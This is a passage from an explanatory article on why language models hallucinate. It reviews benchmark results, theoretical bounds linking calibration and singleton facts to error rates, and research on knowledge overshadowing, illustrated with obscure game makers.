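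For plausible software that does not exist, the hallucination rate fell from 88% among models with up to 7 billion weights to 61% among those with 80 billion or more. For theoretical impossibilities, it fell from 84% to 32%. Size probably helps more with impossibilities because they follow from general rules that a model can learn from textbooks and apply to new cases, whereas no general rule determines whether somebody has published a package with a particular name. Even the largest models used non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages in 85% of cases.

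MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models, but when Dasu and colleagues asked it how to clean up users' text with @secure-io/sanitize, one of the invented packages, it described a lightweight tool from Microsoft and gave installation instructions. Microsoft does publish many JavaScript packages, so this error resembles crediting an obscure game to a famous studio, but a single reply cannot show whether the model would name Microsoft consistently. Dasu and colleagues do not report how often models credited invented software to a well-known company. In another case, gpt-oss 120B credited a non-existent algorithm to a mix of real and invented authors.

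How the name looked made a large difference. Models used a misspelled name of a real package in only 14% of cases, but they used correctly spelled, non-existent JavaScript packages in 94%. If the same holds elsewhere, models may reject awkward names like "You Are My Heart Places" more easily than the title of a convincing knockoff. Jung and Gonen's rates may then understate the problem for invented games that would fool people.

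The way a request was framed also mattered. Requests for an example to go in a company's internal documentation produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a routine task sounds as though somebody has already approved it, while a question leaves room for doubt. But they worded each request only one way, so some of the difference could come from that particular wording.

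The models in this study were not overcautious. When the team gave them 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 replies. The main reservation about the high rates is that the team wrote the false names by hand to be convincing, and everyday requests contain far fewer false names. The study also tested none of the leading closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

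### Right answers, wrong answers and blanks

Researchers have also tested those newer models on real but obscure facts, using short questions with one correct answer and no web search. The shares of questions that a model gets right, gets wrong and leaves unanswered all matter. Reports often combine them into a single score, which can hide whether a model leaves many questions unanswered or gets them wrong.

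*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two small models answered few of them correctly, with GPT-4o mini getting 8.6% right and Claude 3 Haiku 5.1%. But GPT-4o mini answered nearly every question and got 90.5% wrong, while Haiku left three quarters unanswered and got 19.6% wrong. These error rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because a question stayed in the set only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong.

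The original set was also repetitive, with 119 questions about when various towns in Colombia were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions and corrected some of the answers. It ranks models by an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same score, 28.3 and 28.2, but Opus got about 16% of all the questions wrong and Flash about 69%. With search and other tools, the models performed nearly perfectly.

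The most current scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of 6,000 questions, which are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing does not automatically raise it. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

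Their "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are false. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from before the latest revision, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, is MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably knows very few of the answers.

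When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026 with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one with 44. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped the questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower than before. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54.

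The next table shows the three figures separately. Most of the percentages in the last two columns, and Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers, are approximate figures calculated from the published scores. "Blank or partial" includes the few answers that were correct but not detailed enough. Rows from different tests are not comparable because the questions differ.

| Source | Model | Right | Wrong | Blank or partial |
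| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haas and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| Haas and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| Jackson and colleagues, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Artificial Analysis, earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

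Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers in the October ranking. But it gives wrong answers to about two thirds of the remaining questions, despite the instruction to answer only when confident. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but makes less than a quarter as many errors. Gemini 4 Argon, which is not in the table, has the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, 4%. It therefore got at most 4% of all the questions wrong, though the share of errors among the answers it gave could be higher if it left many questions blank.

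Which model is better depends on what the person will do with the answers. Someone who checks every fact anyway may prefer Fable, because it gives more correct leads. Carbon would be better for someone who copies the answers straight into a list of games, though they would have to accept the gaps.

A model that lacks information about something real can also wrongly cast doubt on its existence. Haas and colleagues quote a reply to a question about the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. The model wrote that it could not find such a player, and suggested that the name might be slightly different or that he might not be known mainly as a footballer. He is real, and his full name is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. A model could make the same mistake about the maker of an obscure game.

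Games have little weight in these scores. AA-Omniscience covers six subject areas, which are business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. SimpleQA's instructions to question writers mention video games, but Wei and colleagues report one set of figures per model for all topics together. They list Wikipedia as a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Google's closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that interest many users and requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so it can cover famous games but not knockoffs that Wikipedia never mentions.

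## Why can a model not learn every such fact from its training text?

Even a large model trained on plenty of accurate text may not learn who made every game. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would still produce falsehoods if its training text contained none. This argument covers only pretraining, and they attribute the errors that survive post-training to the fact that most tests reward guessing.

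### Producing a statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues link producing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that if a model judges badly, and its probabilities are roughly right overall, it must also produce many falsehoods.

In the example of the invented copies of F, the famous puzzle game, 20 title words, 50 studios and 5 years made 5,000 possible descriptions of a copy, and 10 of them matched real games. If V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of errors, then |V| = 10 and |E| = 4,990, where the vertical bars give the size of a set.

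We define two probability distributions over these 5,000 descriptions. The first, p, gives the frequency of each description in the kind of text the model learns from, and the second, q, gives the probability that the model produces it. That text is free of errors, so p is 0 for every description in E, and we suppose it is 0.1 for each of the ten real copies. The model's error rate is the total probability that q assigns to E.

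A base model does not pass judgement on statements, but its probabilities can stand in for verdicts. Kalai and colleagues treat a statement as accepted if q gives it more than 1/|E|, which is about 0.0002 here, and as rejected otherwise. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from p and half are errors picked at random from E. The misclassification rate is the share of this test that the model gets wrong. The theorem is:

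error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the real text.

Suppose the training text describes only eight of the ten copies. A model that has learned this text well gives each of the eight a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 4,992 descriptions, putting each far below the threshold. It therefore wrongly rejects the two copies missing from the text. Those two make up 20% of the real text and 10% of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.1. The accepted statements make up 80% of both the real text and the model's output, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.002, or 19.8%. The actual rate, which consists entirely of invented copies, is 0.2 × 4,990/4,992, or just under 20%.

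The general proof treats accepted false statements and rejected true statements separately. Each false statement that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Rejected true statements raise the error rate indirectly. If they make up 20% of real text and δ is 0, then 20% of the model's output also consists of statements it rejects, whether true or false. True statements can account for very little of that 20%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

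All of this would apply to any system that fits a probability distribution to text. It doesn't depend on the design of the neural network or on producing one token at a time.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The model in this example invents copies because it assigns 20% of its probability to copies that did not appear in its training text. Pretraining encourages this because the logarithmic penalty is severe when the text contains something to which the model gave a very low probability.

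If the model reserved only 1% instead of 20%, it would do slightly better on the 80% of new text about the eight familiar copies and much worse on the remaining 20%. The part of the average penalty that depends on this choice would rise from −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, about 0.50, to −0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01, about 0.93.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Adam Kalai gave at MIT, derive the general case in a few lines. Let A be the set of accepted statements. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by 1 + α, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The average penalty changes by

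ln(1 + α q(A)) − p(A) ln(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this expression is q(A) − p(A), which equals δ or −δ. If δ is not 0, a small change in α lowers the penalty, so training could still easily improve the model.

The average penalty here is measured over new text from the same source. A model trained on one small collection hundreds of times could lower its penalty on that collection by memorising it and reserving no probability for unseen text. Large-scale pretraining mostly avoids this because it repeats most documents only a few times, if at all.

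There is also some evidence that base models are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which compares the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less closely afterwards. But choosing between four options is very different from naming a game's maker, so the chart supports the assumption only indirectly.

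The theorem allows for models that make no errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything. That reply is its only accepted statement and makes up all of its output, but is rare in real text. Horokh and Rizzo point out that δ is then close to 1, so the theorem does not require any errors. A model that only repeats the eight copies it has read about also makes no errors. Its accepted statements make up 100% of its output and 80% of real text, so δ is 0.2, which cancels the errors the theorem would otherwise require. Both models avoid falsehoods by being poor predictors of text, and pretraining selects for good predictors.

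### Counting the facts that appear once

Nobody can directly count the games missing from a training text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often such missing things would come up. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied it to language models, and Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover models that are asked questions and may decline to answer.

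Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements about who made which game, and 200 of them are the only mention of their game. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention its game. The next statement from the same source should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of being about a game that the 1,000 never mention.

The singleton rate is this share, 200/1,000. Its denominator is the number of training statements, including any that say "I don't know", not the number of games. If the 1,000 statements covered only 300 games, the 200 that appear once would be two thirds of them, but the singleton rate would still be 20%.

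If each of 50 studios is equally likely to have made a game missing from the training text, a guess at its maker will be wrong 98% of the time. Such games account for 20% of the questions, so a calibrated model that answered correctly about every other game would err on 0.2 × 0.98 = 19.6% of all questions. A real model also gets some of the other games wrong, so the predicted error rate for a base model is roughly 20% or more.

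That is an estimate, and what Kalai and colleagues can guarantee is weaker. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). With 49 wrong studios, 2/|E| is about 0.04. The other correction is enormous for small collections. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0.

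| Training statements (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Guaranteed error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 4% |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 12% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 14% |

For 1,000 statements the guarantee gives no useful bound, and it won't until N reaches about half a million. Turing's estimate is usually far more accurate than this worst case suggests, so 20% remains a sensible expectation for the smaller collection, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

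The proof also covers a calibrated model that remembers every fact in its training text, including the singletons, and errs only on facts the text left out. The result therefore doesn't show that a model gets wrong the facts it has read only once. The 200 singletons matter because they indicate how many other facts the text left out.

The 20% figure also depends on people asking about games in the same proportions as the text discusses them, so that most questions would be about famous games. A collector compiling a list of forgotten knockoffs asks about missing games much more often, and should expect a much higher error rate.

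### Facts with and without a pattern

The singleton theorem applies to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where the right answer is picked at random from equally likely possibilities and knowing one answer doesn't help to predict another. Birthdays are close to arbitrary in this sense. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because he was born in the autumn.

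Horokh and Rizzo contrast grammar with birthdays. A few rules cover a huge number of sentences, so a model can learn grammar from a limited sample and apply it to sentences it has never read. Learning a thousand people's birthdays does not help it predict the next person's. The day of the month on which a game came out is as arbitrary as a birthday, but the game's maker usually is not, because the genre, title and platform all carry information about who made it.

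This difference changes both how many errors the model makes and what kind. In two example cases, every game is missing from the training text. In the first, each of 50 studios is equally likely to have made each game. In the second, each title contains a word from F's title, and studio A made 90% of such games, while the other 49 studios made equal shares of the rest. In both cases, the model picks each studio with its true probability.

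| | No pattern | Strong pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers, all missing games | 98% | 19% |
| Wrong answers, missing games not made by A | 98% | 99.8% |
| Answers naming A, missing games not made by A | 2% | 90% |

The pattern removes most of the errors on missing games. If missing games account for 20% of questions, the overall error rate falls from 19.6% to 3.8%. Applying the singleton theorem here would give a badly wrong result, because it assumes that all answers are equally likely and they are not.

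Because of the pattern, the model usually gives A as its wrong answer for the exceptions, which include nearly every knockoff. This hardly changes the error rate for them, since a blind guess would almost always have been wrong too. Pretraining doesn't discourage the habit, because it gives the right answer for nine games in ten.

The same limit appears in an assumption of the earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), which examines their proof, explains that the theorem requires every unseen statement to be about equally likely to be true, given the training text. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker version that lets these probabilities differ from the average by a factor of up to r. In the patterned case, "studio A made this game" has a 90% chance of being true and the average over 50 studios is 2%, so r would have to be 45. The guarantee weakens as r grows, so it is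 of little use when a single guess is this likely to be right.

Many answers contain both kinds of fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, the wrong universities and the years 2005 and 2007. All three titles suit a researcher in his field, so the models did well on what they could infer from similar people and theses, but not on particulars such as the exact title and year.

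### When the text does contain the answer

Unlike the games discussed so far, which are absent from the training text, the obscure game G appears on a handful of its pages. The singleton theorem gives no reason to expect errors about such a game, because a model could have remembered what those pages said.

In 2023, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for base models to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Yet models were already notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) return to this puzzle in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the 2025 paper, published in *Nature*. They reason that publishing exists to make work known, so a book or article usually appears on several web pages,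 in reading lists and in other people's references. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, but models still invent them. They suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

Publishers advertise games, shops list them and reviewers write about them, so even a minor commercial game tends to be mentioned several times. If a model names the wrong maker for such a game, the error is more likely to be a failure of the model than the result of a gap in its training text.

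Kalai and colleagues use the term "poor model" for cases where a model cannot represent the distinction it needs, or could represent it but has not learned it well. Their example of the first kind is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction after both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on.

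A model that represented games only by genre and one title word would have the same trouble with F and G. If it were asked about each equally often and had to choose between studios A and B, it could be right at most half the time.

Large language models are not that limited, since they receive the whole title and remember many obscure facts. If they get G wrong, it is more likely that they could have learned to separate it from F but did not. Kalai and colleagues' theory allows for this but does not explain it. The theory includes a term for the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could achieve, but nobody has measured that term for games or anything similar. The label "poor model" therefore only indicates where to look for an explanation, which has to come from experiments on how a common entity displaces a similar, rarer one.

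The distinction is still useful, because a better model can correct a poor one's errors without any new facts. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1. Models receive text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model cannot work out a game's maker this way, but it could get G's maker right by making better use of the few pages about G. If the text contained nothing about a game, a model could name the maker correctly only by luck or because the pattern happened to hold.

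### Leaving things out to avoid errors

A model could also avoid inventing games by mentioning only those it has read about many times, but it would then leave out most real knockoffs. Researchers have studied this conflict between validity (producing nothing false) and breadth (covering the full range of what is true).

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes language generation as a game against an opponent. The opponent picks one set of strings from a known list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the chosen set. The game involves no probabilities, and the algorithm is never told whether its strings are correct.

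Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on, and the examples so far are 8, 24 and 40. The number 56 is certain to be valid, because it belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. The number 10 is valid only if the opponent chose the multiples of 2. An algorithm that outputs only multiples of 8 will make no errors, but it may leave out up to three quarters of the set. A further example such as 10 would show that the opponent chose the multiples of 2. In harder collections, no finite number of examples is enough for the algorithm to be sure which set the opponent chose.

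Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can succeed even then, as long as the list of candidates is countable. Their algorithm moves to narrower and narrower sets, so it may end up producing only a small part of the valid strings. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define breadth as covering the whole set and show that, for many collections, generators that go beyond their examples must either produce invalid strings or miss part of the set. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends this result to all the formal definitions of breadth that researchers had proposed by then.

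Later work has softened this result by requiring less breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth by density, roughly the share of the true set that an algorithm covers in the long run. An algorithm that listed only the square numbers would never run out, but squares become so rare among the whole numbers that their density is zero. Earlier algorithms could also have zero density. Kleinberg and Wei give an algorithm that eventually stops producing invalid output and still covers a positive share of the true set. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how large that share can be under two definitions of density.

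These theorems are about infinite sets and what happens eventually, so they give no error rate for any chatbot. They are relevant to games because the algorithm gets much the same kind of evidence as a model does from training text. The opponent only reveals members of the set and never says that something is not a member. Training text likewise describes thousands of games that exist but almost never includes a statement that a game with a particular title does not. From such text a model can learn what knockoffs are like, but not which plausible ones don't exist. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* leaves open what further information would let a generator be both valid and broad. For games, a complete catalogue would provide it, because a title's absence would then be evidence that no such game exists.

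### How far the argument reaches

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models that predict text well. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Several other writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued this in 2024 from the limits of what computers can calculate, and *Scientific American* ran an article that year headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Readers could easily take Kalai and colleagues' theorem as support for this view, although they disagree with it.

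The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that a model could keep its wide knowledge and lose its errors, because such a system would answer very few questions. It does suggest that post-training is a place to look for improvement, since a post-trained model no longer has to match the distribution of its training text and can replace its guesses with abstentions. The 2026 version concludes that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated, as measured by δ, because they say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text.

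The assumption that training text contains no errors is unrealistic, but it lets Kalai and colleagues show that copied falsehoods are not the only source of error. They expect real text, with its mistakes, to produce even more errors. This is reasonable, though they do not prove it.

*Innovation* points out that one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds contains a term that grows with the amount of training text, so the bound gives no information once the text is large enough. A further assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements removes this term. *Innovation* also separates the conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the conclusion that it does so at a particular rate. The first is easy to prove, since any model that gives every string some probability will eventually produce a false one. Users care about the rate, and proving a result about it requires the stronger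 assumptions.

Experiments offer some support for the rate. According to the 2026 version, follow-up work by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the predicted relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. This is the theorists' own summary, and the evidence concerns facts that follow no pattern, so it supports the account of release dates more than the account of makers.

The theory only partly covers questions about games that don't exist. The example of the ten copies covers a model that invents a game while listing or describing games unprompted, but not a model that is asked who made a non-existent game. The version of the theorem for questions assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Training text rarely contains questions about non-existent games followed by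 a correct denial, so a base model has few examples of the right response and many of titles followed by the name of a studio. Kalai and colleagues list such mismatches between training and use as another cause of error, but their bounds do not measure how many errors these mismatches add.

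## How does a well-known game displace a little-known one?

A model may credit the obscure game G to studio A, the maker of the famous game F, even though its training text names studio B as G's maker. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe how this can happen. Most questions have one part in common with many other questions and another part that sets them apart, and a model sometimes answers as if only the common part were there. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing and regard it as a form of overgeneralisation.

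### Answering only part of the question

Let X be everything that the questions "Who made F?" and "Who made G?" have in common, including the genre and the title word that the two games share. Let f and g be the parts of the titles that differ. The training text supports two true statements:

(X, f) → studio A

(X, g) → studio B

Overshadowing occurs when g makes almost no difference to the model's answer y:

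P(y | X, g) ≈ P(y | X)

The model then combines half of each statement into a false one, (X, g) → studio A. (The paper misprints this line and gives one of the true statements instead.)

Suppose studio A appears in such a context 100 times in the training text for each time studio B does. When someone asks about G, a model that ignores g will give studio A a probability of 100/101, or 99%. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it will give 10/11, or 91%. The same model is nearly always right about F, so nobody will notice the problem until they ask about G.

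Zhang and colleagues first looked for the effect in OLMo 7B, because its training text, Dolma, is public. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. This is weak evidence, since they tried only a handful of prompts and calculated no error rate. A count of zero would also mean that Dolma contained no rarer knowledge for the more common knowledge to overshadow, although the count must be too low if the model had learned about Li from that text.

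### Training models on lopsided facts

For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues further trained existing models on invented facts, which the models could not already know. For example, they gave made-up events random future dates and trained the models to answer when each event happened. In each set, most events had the same answer and a few had a different one, with ratios from 10:1 to 100:1. Training went through the data 40 times.

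*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, includes some of the training data for a similar task about places. The answer is "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. One of the Dubai events is a man accepting a job and moving to Paris, and the Istanbul event is a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London. The descriptions don't indicate the answer, so a model has to memorise which event belongs to Istanbul.

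The team measures the relative hallucination rate, which is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question divided by the probability that it gives that answer to the common question. If a model names studio A for F 90% of the time and for G 45% of the time, its relative rate is 50%. A model that ignores g completely treats the two questions alike, so its relative rate is 100% whatever the ratio. Other wrong answers don't count, so a relative rate of 50% doesn't mean that the model gets the other half right.

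The table shows the relative rates in per cent at the lowest and highest ratios. All five models came out between 2021 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

| Model and size in billions of weights | Dates, 10:1 | Dates, 100:1 | Places, 10:1 | Places, 100:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7 | 45.7 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral, 7 | 36.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J, 6 | 24.0 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 76.0 |
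| Phi-2, 2.8 | 23.1 | 50.1 | 32.6 | 67.9 |
| Pythia, 0.4 | 16.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.0 |

Every model did worse at the higher ratio. Zhang and colleagues say this is to be expected, because the shared part of the question then points more strongly to the common answer. But that explains only a small part of the rise if a model either uses the description and answers correctly, or ignores it and answers in proportion to the training data. On that assumption, Llama 2's relative rate of 45.7% at 10:1 means that it ignored the description about 48% of the time. Ignoring it equally often at 100:1 would have given a rate of about 48%. The actual rate was 70.5%, which means that it ignored the description about 71% of the time. More lopsided training text therefore seems to make the model worse at using the description.

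The 2025 results call for some caution because the dataset has 1,980 statements per task, but its design leaves only ten rare statements at each ratio. The team also raised the ratio by adding common statements, so the 100:1 training set is about nine times as large as the 10:1 set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate more on the same kind of task, so some of the rise in hallucination could come from the larger number of new facts. A balanced training set of the same size would have separated this effect from that of the ratio.

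### Why training favours the common answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing comes from the same process that lets a model generalise. Each training statement changes the weights in some direction. If many statements change them in the same direction, the weights come to encode a pattern that also applies to new cases. The team measured this agreement with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which rose and fell with the hallucination rate. Stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small and usually helps a model generalise, also increased hallucination.

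The logarithmic penalty used in training helps to explain why. At 10:1, a model that ignores the difference between F and G has an average penalty of

−(10/11) ln(10/11) − (1/11) ln(1/11) ≈ 0.30

per statement. At 100:1, the average is only about 0.06. Learning to tell the games apart could remove this penalty entirely, but at the higher ratio there is only about a fifth as much to gain per statement. The penalty on each statement about G is larger at 100:1 (4.6 instead of 2.4), but such statements are so rare that they have little effect on the average. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a later study of overshadowing, accordingly includes the rare statements' share of the total penalty among the factors it examines.

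Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a model's error on the common statements. One of its terms is √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of common statements and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. With δ at 1%, this term falls from 0.48 for 10 statements to 0.15 for 100. The theorem therefore suggests that a model becomes more reliable about F as F's share of the text grows. It sets no upper or lower limit on errors about G, so the evidence that better generalisation about F causes those errors comes from the experiments.

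### Are larger models worse?

In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues make the surprising claim that larger models overshadow more. They argue that larger models generalise better and so more readily extend the common answer to the rare case. If so, a larger model would make the wrong-maker error more often.

Their comparison doesn't establish this. The five models in the table come from different developers, who trained them on different text. They were also fine-tuned differently, with weight updates after every statement for the three largest models and after every sixteen statements for the other two. The learning rate and number of passes were the same for all five, so the largest models received sixteen times as many updates for the same data.

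The Pythia models allow the fairest comparison because the team trained them all on random sequences of tokens with identical settings. The average relative rate was 77.3% for the smallest model (0.16 billion weights) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). The three sizes in between all averaged between 78% and 79%. At 100:1, the smallest model did slightly worse than the largest, with 95.8% compared with 92.7%. Phi-2, which had the same size and settings as the largest Pythia, averaged 88.7%, so the model family made more difference than a seventeenfold increase in size.

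Other studies find that larger models recall more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues in which accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one family. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic comes up. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion weights failed to recognise the thing they had to describe in 54.75% of cases, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. Errors in specific details fell much less, by about 25%. The commercial models differ from the smaller open ones in more than size, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Llama and Pythia.

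Larger models don't always hallucinate less either. Dasu and colleagues compared two gpt-oss models that share a training recipe, one with 20 billion weights and the other with 120 billion. Both hallucinated on 46% of the trick programming requests.

A larger model can be more accurate and still show more overshadowing. Suppose a small model names G's maker correctly 20% of the time, answers "studio A" 30% of the time and names another studio 50% of the time. A larger model is right 50% of the time, answers "studio A" 40% of the time and names another studio 10% of the time. If both always get F right, the larger model has the higher relative rate, at 40% against 30%, although it makes far fewer errors. It would help if researchers reported all three shares, because a buyer cannot judge which model to trust from the relative rate alone.

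### A formula for the rate

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random token sequences, so that they controlled everything the models had read. They found that the relative hallucination rate R followed three similar formulas:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, and S is the number of weights in the model. L is the length of the whole question, in tokens, divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. The other symbols are constants that the team fitted to the results. Each formula describes the effect of varying one factor while the other two stay fixed.

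According to the first formula, each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points. Llama 2's results on dates roughly fit this. Its rate rose by 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1, and a line through those two results gives 63% at 50:1, where the measured rate was 58.8%. If F has a thousand times as much text as G, which is plausible for a hit and an obscure copy, the same line gives about 95%. But the team tested no ratio above 100:1, and the line passes 100% at about 1,550:1, so the actual rate must level off somewhere.

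The formula for L implies that adding detail to a question should help a model only if the detail is true of G alone. A question of 12 tokens, two of which distinguish G from F, has an L of 6. Adding 24 tokens about rules that both games share raises L to 18, which should make the wrong answer, "studio A", more likely.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of this from a newer model, GPT-4o. They changed Schrödinger's famous thought experiment, in which a cat's survival depends on a radioactive atom, so that the cat was already dead when it was placed in the box. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. In a longer version that described the apparatus, the cat was still dead, but GPT-4o answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that goes in alive.

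The team tested the formulas by using the models trained on random tokens to predict the rates of fine-tuned models on tasks such as dates, places and logic. The predictions missed by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, so if the actual rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%. This is impressive for models trained on such different material. But the team designed both datasets around the same lopsided sets, and the fine-tuned models were again no newer than 2023. The team could not test the law on what models learn in ordinary pretraining, because nobody can count precisely how often a large collection of text expresses a given fact.

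For current systems, the evidence is mostly single examples. The one most like naming the wrong maker of a game involves a research paper, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, by Yi Tay and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote it, they got the name Kaplan, the lead author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws. The two papers' titles share a phrase, as the titles of F and G share a word. But one answer cannot show whether the model consistently outputs Kaplan's name for papers with that phrase in the title.

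### Errors about facts that the model knows

The overshadowing experiments don't show whether a model didn't learn the rare fact or learned it but didn't use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a test that can distinguish the two. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists.

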